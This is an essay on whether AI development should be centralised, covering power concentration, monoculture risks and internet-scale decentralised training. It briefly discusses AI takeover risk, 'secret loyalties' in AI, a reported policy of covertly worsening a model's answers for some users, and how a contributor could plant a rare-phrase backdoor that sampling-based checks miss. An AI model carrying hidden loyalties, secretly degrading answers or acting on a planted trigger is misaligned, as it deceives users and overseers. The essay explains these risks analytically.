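| Racing in the West | Less racing | Teams inside the project may compete, and regulation could slow several projects too |
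| Racing with China | Pooled chips could extend the American lead | China may merge its own projects, and the American one may become slow and bureaucratic |
| Security | Fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them | A bigger prize attracts stronger and earlier attacks |
| Power | Much more concentrated | Good design could limit the project's power |

A longer lead over China should reduce racing, because the leader has time to pause when the AI becomes dangerous. But if the United States merges its projects to beat China, politicians may find it harder to order a pause, however long the lead. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Racing within the West has some benefits, since competitors have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research.

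The effect of centralisation on security depends on who is trying to steal the parameters. A single well-protected project would probably keep out terrorists and smaller states, but it might not keep out China, which has more resources and would try harder. A very large project would also have many employees and buildings to protect, possibly more than several smaller projects combined.

A single Western AI project would probably concentrate power more than several competing projects would. It would have no Western competitor with the knowledge and motive to expose secret loyalties in its AI or other abuses. Without competitors, it also wouldn't have to sell good products to survive, so it would have less reason to sell its best AI and the rest of the world would have less access. It would become more closely tied to the government, partly because a president has time to deal closely with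 only a few projects. The law could require the project to sell access and submit to outside checks, but a powerful project might later ignore those requirements.

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because of this concentration of power. They call the question very uncertain and say that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. They would reconsider if:

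- only a single project could be made secure enough;
- regulation couldn't slow a race between Western companies;
- China turned out to be unable to speed up in response;
- someone designed a single project that couldn't easily abuse its power.

The case for centralising AI also depends on how likely an AI takeover is. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and they haven't modelled how that risk compares with the risk from concentrated power. If centralising cut the chance of a takeover by a tenth, it would remove five percentage points of risk for someone who puts that chance at 50%, but only one for someone who puts it at 10%. A small rise in the risk of dictatorship could cancel out the one-point reduction.

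### Arrangements in between

Davidson and Hadshar think the number of AI projects matters less than how well a government designs the arrangement. For example, several developers could compete but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable AI. Or a single project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Both designs separate the power to build the most dangerous systems from the power to decide how people use them. Both still need a trustworthy regulator, and many developers may be hard to police.

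**Public computing** would allow more people to work on advanced models. Konwinski proposes a research commons, supported by public and charitable money and help from companies, where scientists from many institutions would share powerful computers and access to the best models. Because he thinks safety comes from many people finding and correcting errors, he wants researchers to be able to work at the frontier without joining a closed laboratory, though he doesn't want openness at all costs.

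Konwinski illustrates the danger of concentrated power with an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen Claude's answers for users who appeared to be training rival systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. He objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

Konwinski also compares the commons with the internet, which stayed open because a few people chose open technical standards. But anyone can adopt a standard at little cost, while every new frontier model needs an expensive training run. He acknowledges that the commons won't match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes that scarcity will lead it to ideas they overlook. With a smaller budget, the commons couldn't stop a company with a decisive lead. It could, however, supply independent experts able to recognise abuses, one of the things Davidson and Hadshar fear a single project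 would remove.

A 2024 essay from the policy institute Chatham House argues that decentralising AI power should be a policy goal comparable to antitrust. It cites BLOOM, an open language model that more than 1,000 researchers helped to build and that works in 46 languages. This public effort showed promise but also limits, because BLOOM appeared in 2022 and was comparable to GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced two years earlier.

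Professional bodies could share control over how people use AI. In *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers rejects proposals to hand AI over to local communities because it is often unclear which community should decide, and activists may dominate its meetings. He also applies Marx's objection to the anarchist Proudhon that changing who owns production can't decentralise it if the process itself requires centralisation.

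His alternative draws on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared fisheries, forests and water. In the arrangements that lasted, the users made the rules and noticed violations as they worked. Several safeguards overlapped, and larger bodies supported the local ones. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations divide the water in each canal, and a court that has met outside Valencia's cathedral for at least five centuries settles disputes between them.

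Chalmers wants the people with the relevant knowledge to make decisions about AI. Oncologists would set norms for AI in cancer treatment, because they learn what works by using it. A licensing body could refuse to certify unsafe practices, an insurer could charge more to cover them, and a public buyer could reject products that don't meet professional standards. States would deal with problems that no profession can handle, such as protecting the parameters of frontier models. Belshaw calls this "bounded decentralisation" in *The concentration of power in AI labs*. A wider framework coordinates local actors, sets their limits and provides for intervention when something goes wrong.

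These bodies have interests of their own. One reader of Chalmers's essay objects that taxi drivers might declare self-driving cars unsafe to protect their jobs. Another warns that institutions won't resist the AI companies if refusing would harm them too much. Chalmers accepts that these arrangements don't change who builds frontier models. They restrain a company that needs customers, but would have little effect on one that could use its AI to seize power directly.

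### Do decentralised projects stay decentralised?

Some developers stop releasing their models openly when the models become valuable. The Chatham House essay gives two examples. OpenAI began as a non-profit committed to openness, but by 2023 it was saying that it had been wrong about openness. The French company Mistral started as an open-source laboratory in 2023, but kept Mistral Large closed early the next year. People who already have an open-weight model can keep it, but they can't make its developer publish the next one.

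Chips create another dependence. A thousand organisations may each run their own copy of a model and still rent their machines from the same few cloud companies. Those companies could raise prices or cut customers off. Training models across scattered machines might reduce this dependence, though slow connections limit the approach.

Tokens can concentrate votes. Some blockchain projects give people votes in proportion to the tokens they own, which they can buy and sell. Suppose one person holds 40% of the tokens and 600 others hold 0.1% each. The largest holder can outvote the other 600 combined whenever those 600 vote with less than two thirds of their tokens. Giving small supporters more weight has problems too. Buterin has worked on quadratic funding, which favours projects with many small donors over those with a few large ones. He reports that critics see it as a popularity contest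 that funds visible products but not essential background work. Having experts decide reduces this problem but favours the experts' friends.

Talent also gathers where the computers and money are. Within open communities, a few administrators often have nearly complete control. In *Governable Spaces*, Schneider calls this "implicit feudalism" and blames both culture and the design of online platforms.

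Members of an ordinary open-source project can respond to a bad leader by copying the code and carrying on without them. Members of a frontier model project could also copy the current model, but they would need their own researchers and a very large amount of computing power to build a better one.

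## Does spreading AI development make it better informed and more resilient?

Some arguments for decentralised AI would apply even if nobody abused their power. With many developers, AI might draw on knowledge that a single developer would miss, be less likely to fail everywhere at once, and improve through more varied experiments. These arguments support letting people choose and adapt AI systems locally. They give less support to having many developers train frontier models, because models from different developers tend to make similar mistakes and each is so expensive to train.

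### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners can't run an economy well because they can't gather the knowledge they need. Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, for example, and an estate agent knows of temporary opportunities. Statistics lose such details by lumping together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions.

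That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and people use less of it, although most never learn why.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) separates Hayek's observation that knowledge is dispersed from his conclusion that decisions should be decentralised. The conclusion follows only if the knowledge can't reach a centre in time and in a usable form.

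Some AI developers use the same argument. The company Thinking Machines cited Hayek and wrote that gathering knowledge for a centralised intelligence "faces the same challenge" as central planning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek.

Hayek's argument is most convincing when applied to how people use AI models. A nurse may know that patients in her town describe chest pain with a word that means indigestion elsewhere, which a distant developer would probably never think to ask about. But Hayek accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge. Training a large model depends heavily on such knowledge, including how to design the network and keep thousands of chips working together. His argument therefore gives the nurse a reason to want control over how her clinic adapts a model, but it doesn't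 show that the clinic should train one.

### How much of this knowledge can travel?

Large models already contain much dispersed knowledge, because they learn from the writing of millions of people. They may also be able to collect knowledge that nobody has written down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer unspoken knowledge from experts' decisions and turn it into steps novices can follow.

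In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that advanced AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralisation in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that a headquarters can own, and it lets the headquarters process much more of that data. Their model compares a company that owns all its branches with one whose local managers own them. Managers who own their branches have more reason to learn about local customers, because they keep some of the benefit if they fall out with headquarters. Central ownership makes it easier to coordinate the branches.

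If local knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership is always better in this model. If it can, central ownership is better whenever

*m* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α × (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

Here *N* is the number of branches and *K* is the number that headquarters can keep track of. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by *m*, and α is the share of the value before coordination that the manager could produce without headquarters. For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, if headquarters can keep track of 25 cafés, *m* must be above 4.8 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, *m* only has to be above 1.2.

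Retailers centralised decisions long before language models. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that single-shop firms' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. These cases show that information technology can move decisions to the centre, though chains also grew for other reasons.

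Knowledge can also move from the centre outward. Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that headquarters often has the unspoken knowledge, about marketing and supply chains for instance, while branches follow a manual. A restaurant owner with advanced AI could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. This depends on wide access to AI, and Goldfarb expects competition between several models, including open ones, to encourage it.

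Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will stay local. AI still does worse on rare cases with little data, and on tastes that vary greatly from person to person. Privacy law can stop a company from pooling records. They also warn that centralisation may reduce people's incentives to develop skills. An expert who expects a company to copy her methods may stop improving or sharing them.

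The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate* makes the more basic objection that markets create knowledge that wouldn't otherwise exist. On this view, nobody knows what customers would pay for a new product until someone offers it. A central developer could run its own trials, but it would learn only about the products it thought to try.

### Values and languages

Values are harder to collect than facts, because people disagree about values and may change their minds as they discuss them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) contrasts two ways of dealing with disagreement. Developers can combine many people's preferences into a single choice for one AI system, or many authorities can each govern AI in their own area. If a developer combines preferences by majority vote, the minority gets a system that follows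 rules it voted against. With many authorities, a religious school and a secular one could use different rules.

Different communities can apply their own rules to the same model. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that open-weight models make it partly possible to adapt AI to particular communities and uses, including medicine. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that closed models would need better adaptation tools to avoid imposing one default set of values everywhere. It also favours diverse base models (the general models that developers later adapt), because adaptation may not remove what a model has already learned.

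Different AI models can make the same mistakes about less well-documented cultures. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four language models on the world's writing systems, using 12,000 answers. The models tended to be wrong about the same features, such as the direction of writing or whether signs stand for sounds. Their patterns of false attributions had an average correlation of 0.91 between pairs of models. The paper's explanation is that all such models learn from the same written record. Another developer that used this record would probably repeat the mistakes, but people who can read the scripts could correct them.

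Markets won't necessarily pay for that work. Prices reflect what people can afford as well as what they know, so a language whose speakers are few or poor may attract no commercial developer. Its speakers may need public money, or a large developer willing to work with them.

### When every employer uses the same model

The second argument for spreading development is resilience. If everyone relies on one model, a fault in it affects everyone. Researchers call this dependence algorithmic monoculture, a term from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for when many decision makers use the same or similar algorithms.

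Job applications are the usual example. The writer Cathy O'Neil tells the story of Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly before he learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. If ten employers each reject 40% of applicants independently, only about 0.01% of people who apply to all ten are rejected everywhere, compared with 40% if all ten use the same model and cut-off.

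*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, whose algorithms assess applicants by how they play online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would produce.

Few of these applicants had been assessed by exactly the same model twice. Pymetrics trained its models for different clients, but it stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. Models that gave similar weight to the same results made similar decisions.

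For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers measured callbacks and seldom sent the same CV twice, so differences between the CVs could have hidden some agreement between employers.

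Applying more widely would have helped applicants avoid being rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues had 495 pymetrics models assess a random sample of applicants, and every applicant in the results was recommended by at least 52 of them. But applicants who chose among the kinds of jobs that similar people applied for would need 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

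Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that monoculture doesn't leave more people without work if the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. If both use the same ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. If they use different rankings, one person is still left without a job, though it may be someone else. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many.

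This argument is a good answer to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment, which the pymetrics data can't test because they record recommendations, not hires. But it doesn't address the harm to someone kept out of every job by the same mistake. It also applies only when people compete for a fixed number of places. For example, if every hospital's model misses the same disease, no other patient benefits.

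Service failures are similar. Suppose 100 hospitals rely on one AI provider that is unavailable on 1% of days. Replacing it with ten equally reliable providers, each serving ten hospitals, doesn't reduce the average hospital's lost time. If the providers fail independently, at least one is down on about 10% of days, but all ten almost never fail together. This is an improvement if unaffected hospitals can help the affected ones, but it disappears if all ten providers rent machines from the same cloud company.

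### Many developers with similar models

More developers don't guarantee more diversity. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that systems sharing components, such as training data or a base model, will tend to treat the same people badly. The pymetrics data fit this idea, since different models used the same game results. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that monoculture arises partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems, and that adapting the same base model for many uses can add to it.

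Open-weight models could therefore decentralise control while making mistakes more uniform. If a thousand organisations adapt the same free model, nobody can take it away from them, but every version may contain the same security weakness.

Separately trained models also share many errors, as Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning methods and architectures as causes.

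These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so every model's error contains the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters choose unrelated probabilities with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between their errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

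The 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes, and the 0.04 is the variance of each forecaster's probabilities. Two forecasters with nothing in common can therefore show a higher correlation than the three models did. Checking whether models choose the same wrong answer, as Kim and colleagues did, gives better evidence of shared mistakes.

Competition may not produce diversity either. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring, each firm can do better by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm, even though the firms together hire worse people than if they had all kept their own. Hedden and Raghavan point out that the damage is limited when firms can choose, because a firm can profit from finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. In a related model, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by following their own interests.

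Hedden and Raghavan also simulated hiring with 1,000 candidates. Firms hired better people when each used its own algorithm than when they all shared one equally accurate algorithm. But they did best when they shared a single algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates. Diversity helped because it supplied more information, and a centre that had all the information used it better than the separate firms did. The case for a centre therefore depends on whether it can collect that information, which is the question Hayek raised.

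### More approaches to discovery

The third argument is that many teams try more approaches. Suppose researchers are choosing between two training methods, and the better one does badly in its first few trials by chance. If everyone sees the same results and uses whichever method looks better so far, they may all abandon the better one for good. Groups that don't see one another's results are less likely to all make this mistake.

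Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this claim. Given enough time, separate groups are more likely than one group with shared information to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. The proof assumes that everyone always picks what currently looks best. A central developer could avoid the problem by deliberately testing uncertain options, or by giving several teams different approaches, as OpenAI did with its agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

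The separate groups' results are also useful only if someone eventually compares them. If competing laboratories keep their failures secret, they lose much of the benefit of trying different approaches. Publishing everything immediately lets them learn from one another, but they may then all follow the same early success.

Frontier AI is a difficult case because its largest experiments are expensive. Suppose the world has $12 billion to spend and a full training run costs $3 billion. One developer could do four runs and learn from each before starting the next. Four developers splitting the money equally could do one run each, and two of them might try the same thing. Twelve couldn't do any, because each would have only $1 billion. Some duplication is useful for checking whether a result holds up, but few fields would pay $3 billion for a repeat. There may therefore never be enough full-scale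 training runs to meet the theorem's condition of a "long enough period". The theorem fits smaller experiments better, because many groups can afford them.

Konwinski points to medicine and aviation, which became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He adds that the internet's open standards let people build cloud computing and much of the modern software industry without asking permission. These are analogies, and he doesn't measure what open-weight models have added to research.

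Open weights do help outsiders study AI and check one another's claims. Evans and colleagues, who work with a research team at Google, rely on experiments with open-weight reasoning models from other companies. Strengthening the "surprise" feature required access to a model's internal activity, as did the later work that questioned such features. These examples don't show that open weights speed up progress at the frontier, and the models came from companies that could afford to train them.

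### From collective intelligence to decentralised development

Evans and colleagues support the view that intelligence comes from groups. They expect more powerful AI to come from "composing richer social systems" rather than from one enormous model. Their claim is about how AI systems should work together, and it doesn't settle who should own those systems or whether many parties should develop them.

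One company can own every agent in a group. OpenAI controlled all 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes and could have stopped them at any time. A successful group can also have a centre. Cursor's swarm improved when planners made the main design decisions, and even Hayek's market relies on a common currency and on courts that enforce contracts. According to Goldfarb, a platform such as Shopify can supply shared tools while thousands of sellers make their own business decisions. Conversely, a hundred rival developers could each build a model that works alone, which would be decentralised development without collective intelligence.

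The argument needs a further premise, and there are two candidates. The first is the factual claim that **no single owner can assemble the variety and knowledge that the best group needs**. Hayek's argument supports this where people can't or won't hand over what they know. The similarity of models trained by one company also supports it, but the company could reduce that similarity by buying models from others. A fair test would compare agents from independent developers with the most varied team one company could put together, on an equal budget and across many tasks. Earlier experiments found small gains from mixing models, which suggests that the difference may not be large at present.

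The other candidate premise is political. It holds that **no single party should control such a powerful system, even if it could build the best one**. Evans and colleagues come close to this when they write that "power must check power". They want governments to have AI systems that audit those of companies. For example, a labour department's AI could check an employer's hiring algorithm for bias. This premise supports spreading control, but it would do so equally well if the most capable AI were a single model.

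## Can advanced AI be trained and run without a central owner?

Several groups have trained language models over the internet, on machines with many different owners. The largest of these models that anyone can download has 72 billion parameters and performs about as well as older models of similar size trained in data centres. The newest models take about a thousand times as much computation to train. Most of the internet projects also still depend on a single company that sets the rules. Running a finished model without its developer is much easier, if the developer has published the parameters.

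### Why training usually happens in one place

At each step of training, a language model predicts the next words in a batch of text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the errors. To speed this up, developers give each of many machines a copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The machines must average their adjustments before the next step, or the copies will become different from one another. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips exchanging these adjustments several times per second.

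For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, one of these updates is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits, and takes about 19 minutes to send over a 1 Gbit/s line. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) calculates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 training steps. Sending the 70-billion-parameter model's updates for that many steps would alone take more than eight years. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training it this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

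Data centres avoid the problem with connections that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. They also use identical chips, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. Even so, a single failure can stop the whole run. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). Meta could replace a broken chip and restart from a saved copy. Volunteers' machines are slower and less alike, and their owners may switch them off at any time.

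### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Google DeepMind proposed that sites should train separately for long periods and exchange updates only occasionally. Each round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for *H* steps, using a standard method called the inner optimiser.
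3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second method, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared parameters, and every site continues from there.

With *M* sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

where θ stands for the parameters at the start of the round and θₘ for those of site *m* at the end. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and four sites change it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.88. The average difference is 0.09, so simple averaging would give 0.91. DiLoCo's outer optimiser, Nesterov momentum, also takes earlier rounds into account. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, it moves further in the same direction, which produces much better models than simple averaging.

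If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps, they send 500 times less data. The 19-minute transfer then adds about two seconds per step. In Douillard and colleagues' tests with eight sites, the resulting model performed as well as one trained the ordinary way.

Model quality can suffer as sites are added, because each site's copy of the model drifts from the others between exchanges and averaging doesn't fully correct this. Epoch AI cites later results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model. This is a rough estimate, since nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 sites.

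In the original DiLoCo, each site must also have enough memory for the whole model, send its entire update at once, and wait for the slowest site.

### Smaller messages and smaller pieces

Sites can reduce the traffic further by **compressing the updates**, either by storing each number less precisely or by sending only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues did both in *Covenant-72B* (2026). They divided each update into chunks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each chunk. Each number sent needed 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a chunk took 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times less. Each site kept most of what it hadn't sent and added it to its next update, so small changes that kept recurring were eventually sent.

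A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. Epoch AI reports that this, combined with encoding each number in four bits, reduces the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with ordinary training.

Another approach is to **split the model across sites**, so that no machine needs to hold all of it. Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, divides the model's layers into stages. A machine in the first stage processes some text and passes its results to a machine in the second, and so on. Corrections travel back along the same path. Several machines run each stage, so the others can take over when one leaves. Agora compresses the messages between stages about 100-fold. Machines with an ordinary gaming graphics card can take part.

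Slow connections matter less for larger models in this design. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the calculations within each stage. A machine therefore needs only half the connection speed for the same amount of computing. But a bigger model may need more stages, and each extra stage adds a delay.

### Training that doesn't wait

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, removes the need to wait for the slowest site. Groups of chips called learners each train at their own speed. A central program, the syncer, collects one fragment of the model at a time and continues once a minimum number of learners have reported. This minimum can be as low as one, though a short grace period gives others time to report. The syncer gives more weight to learners that have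 processed more text. If a learner fails, the rest continue, and it can catch up when it returns.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated chip failures, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training, even with software that continues on the remaining chips, spent 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for training split among eight learners. The resulting models performed about equally well on language tests, with average scores of 69.7 and 69.8. However, these results rely on simulated failures, and the largest model in any of the experiments had 9 billion parameters.

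This method is useful to a company that owns all the machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that train across several of their own data centres and communities that train over the internet. Companies may want to divide training among sites because no single place can supply enough electricity. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a company could divide a 10-gigawatt training run among a dozen sites, although it expects companies to build much larger single data centres first.

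### What people have trained over the internet

Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis have each led large training runs over the internet. Covenant AI calls its training network Templar.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Approved contributors, with up to 14 machines and 112 chips at a time |
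| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (Templar, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Anyone with the hardware; at least 70 participants in total, about 17 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | Anyone who passed automatic checks; 330 machines in total |

In September 2026, Pluralis also ran a larger model with 13 billion parameters, but its *What is Agora?* describes this run, which used only 62.4 billion tokens, as a test of the system.

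The crypto company 0G Labs (2026) claims the size record with a 107-billion-parameter model, which it says it trained in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile. It made the claim in a press release, where it also promised to retrain the model and publish the new version.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet and with two models trained in data centres, K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tests of school science (ARC-Challenge), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and academic knowledge (MMLU).

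| Model | Trained | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 (65 billion parameters) | In a data centre | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | In a data centre | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

MMLU questions have four options, so Consilience did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B scored close to both data-centre models, although LLaMA-2-70B was trained on nearly twice as much text. But LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and the models were trained on different data with different methods. The comparison shows that a model trained over the internet can be competent, but not how much the slow connections reduced its quality. Pluralis provides a better test of that, because it compared its model with a similar one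 trained centrally. The two models' errors stayed close throughout training.

Covenant-72B's reported efficiency is harder to accept. Lidin and colleagues write that the chips computed for 20 minutes in each round and then waited about 70 seconds, with download speeds of at most 500 Mbit/s. By their compression figures, each update was about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them, one from every other participant in a full round, would take about ten minutes at that speed. The connections may have been faster than stated, or some of the downloading may have happened during the computing phase. If every round had included a ten-minute wait, the chips would have been busy about 67% of the time instead of the reported 94.5%.

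Pluralis-8B ran for 40 days, during which machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. It processed 63% as much text as a data centre with the same computing power would have.

Some later stages of training are easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training software strengthens the reasoning that led to good answers. Machines can generate these attempts separately, even with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to turn an existing 32-billion-parameter model into INTELLECT-2. Prime Intellect went back to centralised training for its successor, INTELLECT-3. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model that Nous adapted entirely on its own distributed network. INTELLECT-2 and Hermes 4.3 both started from models that other companies had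 trained.

### How far it could scale

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B didn't change this much. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

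Epoch AI found that Templar, the largest active network, had about 1/300 of the effective computing power of a frontier data centre. The Covenant-72B run had about 17 participants at a time with eight chips each, or roughly 135 chips in total, though some participants had more than eight.

Training over the internet has grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that it would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Fast growth was easier early on, though, because the runs were tiny.

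Epoch AI uses two other networks to estimate how far the growth could go. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network of that size could train a model in 100 days using about as much computation as GPT-4 required. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money could buy an AI data centre large enough for a frontier training run.

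These examples suggest that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. Epoch AI still thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Such forecasts matter for rules that rely on large data centres being easy to find. Bitcoin is the more optimistic comparison, but people bought mining equipment because they expected to make money. A training network would have to pay its contributors enough to compete with others who want their chips.

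### Strangers as contributors

A project that accepts strangers has to deal with people who send faulty updates, deliberately damage the model or claim payment for work they haven't done. Checking the work by repeating all of it would defeat the purpose of sharing it.

Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet to check contributors' updates by sampling. A program called a validator measures the model's error on a small amount of text, applies one contributor's update and measures the error again. A useful update makes the error smaller. The validator also checks whether the update improves the model more on the text assigned to that contributor than on other text, as it should if the contributor trained on the assigned text. If the opposite happens, the contributor may have copied somebody else's update and gets a negative score.

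The validator keeps a running ranking of contributors and picks the best updates in each round, up to 20. On average, about 24 participants sent updates per round, and 17 of them had their updates used. The software also scales each update to a typical size so that nobody can dominate the average by sending very large changes.

Payment depends on the same checks. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) explains that contributors earn rewards based only on their compressed updates, so they don't have to prove which hardware they used. Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own currency, coordinated the run.

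This system is good at finding useless updates, but it could miss some harmful ones. An update might make the model better at predicting ordinary text while training it to misbehave when a rare phrase appears. A small sample of ordinary text probably wouldn't contain that phrase. One contributor has limited influence in each round, but someone with several accounts would have more.

Pluralis relies more on checking machines before they join. A service called the Authorizer can test whether a machine has enough memory, a fast enough connection and an unmodified copy of the software. It then gives the machine a digital credential and assigns it to a stage. Machines check one another's credentials directly, so they don't need to contact the Authorizer for every exchange. The credentials expire quickly, and Pluralis can expel a participant by refusing to renew its credential. Anyone may apply,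 but the Authorizer is a single service that decides who can join.

### Other ways to share a model

**Federated learning** is older than DiLoCo and has a different purpose, keeping private data where it is. Several hospitals can train copies of a model on their own patients' records and send only the updates to a server, which averages them. Douillard and colleagues describe DiLoCo as a variant of this averaging method. One organisation usually runs the server and chooses the model, so control often stays central even though the data is spread out.

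**Model merging** combines models after they have finished training. One team might adapt a base model to law while another adapts it to medicine. Someone can then combine the two, for example by averaging their parameters. The teams don't have to communicate while they train. Someone still has to train the base model, because merging generally needs models with a common origin. In unrelated models, the same parameter can play completely different roles.

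**Open-weight release** is the simplest way to let people run a model without its developer, wherever it was trained. Hermes 4.3, for example, has about 36 billion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 18 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. A larger model may need several cards or a rented server.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that they had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of general capabilities. The lag may be longer for some skills, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, although open models may also perform worse in private tests because of the outside companies that run them.

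Someone who wants a capable model that no company can take away is therefore much better off downloading an open-weight model than joining a training run. But that option depends on rich companies continuing to publish their models. Pluralis objects that outsiders can't help develop the next version of a model like Llama, see its training data or afford to repeat the training.

Pluralis wants contributors to own models collectively. In its design, each contributor holds only part of the model, so nobody can copy it and run it elsewhere. The network could then charge for access and pay the people who trained the model. Payment would give contributors a reason to take part, but users would lose the main advantage of open weights and depend on the network much as customers now depend on a company.

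### Who is in control?

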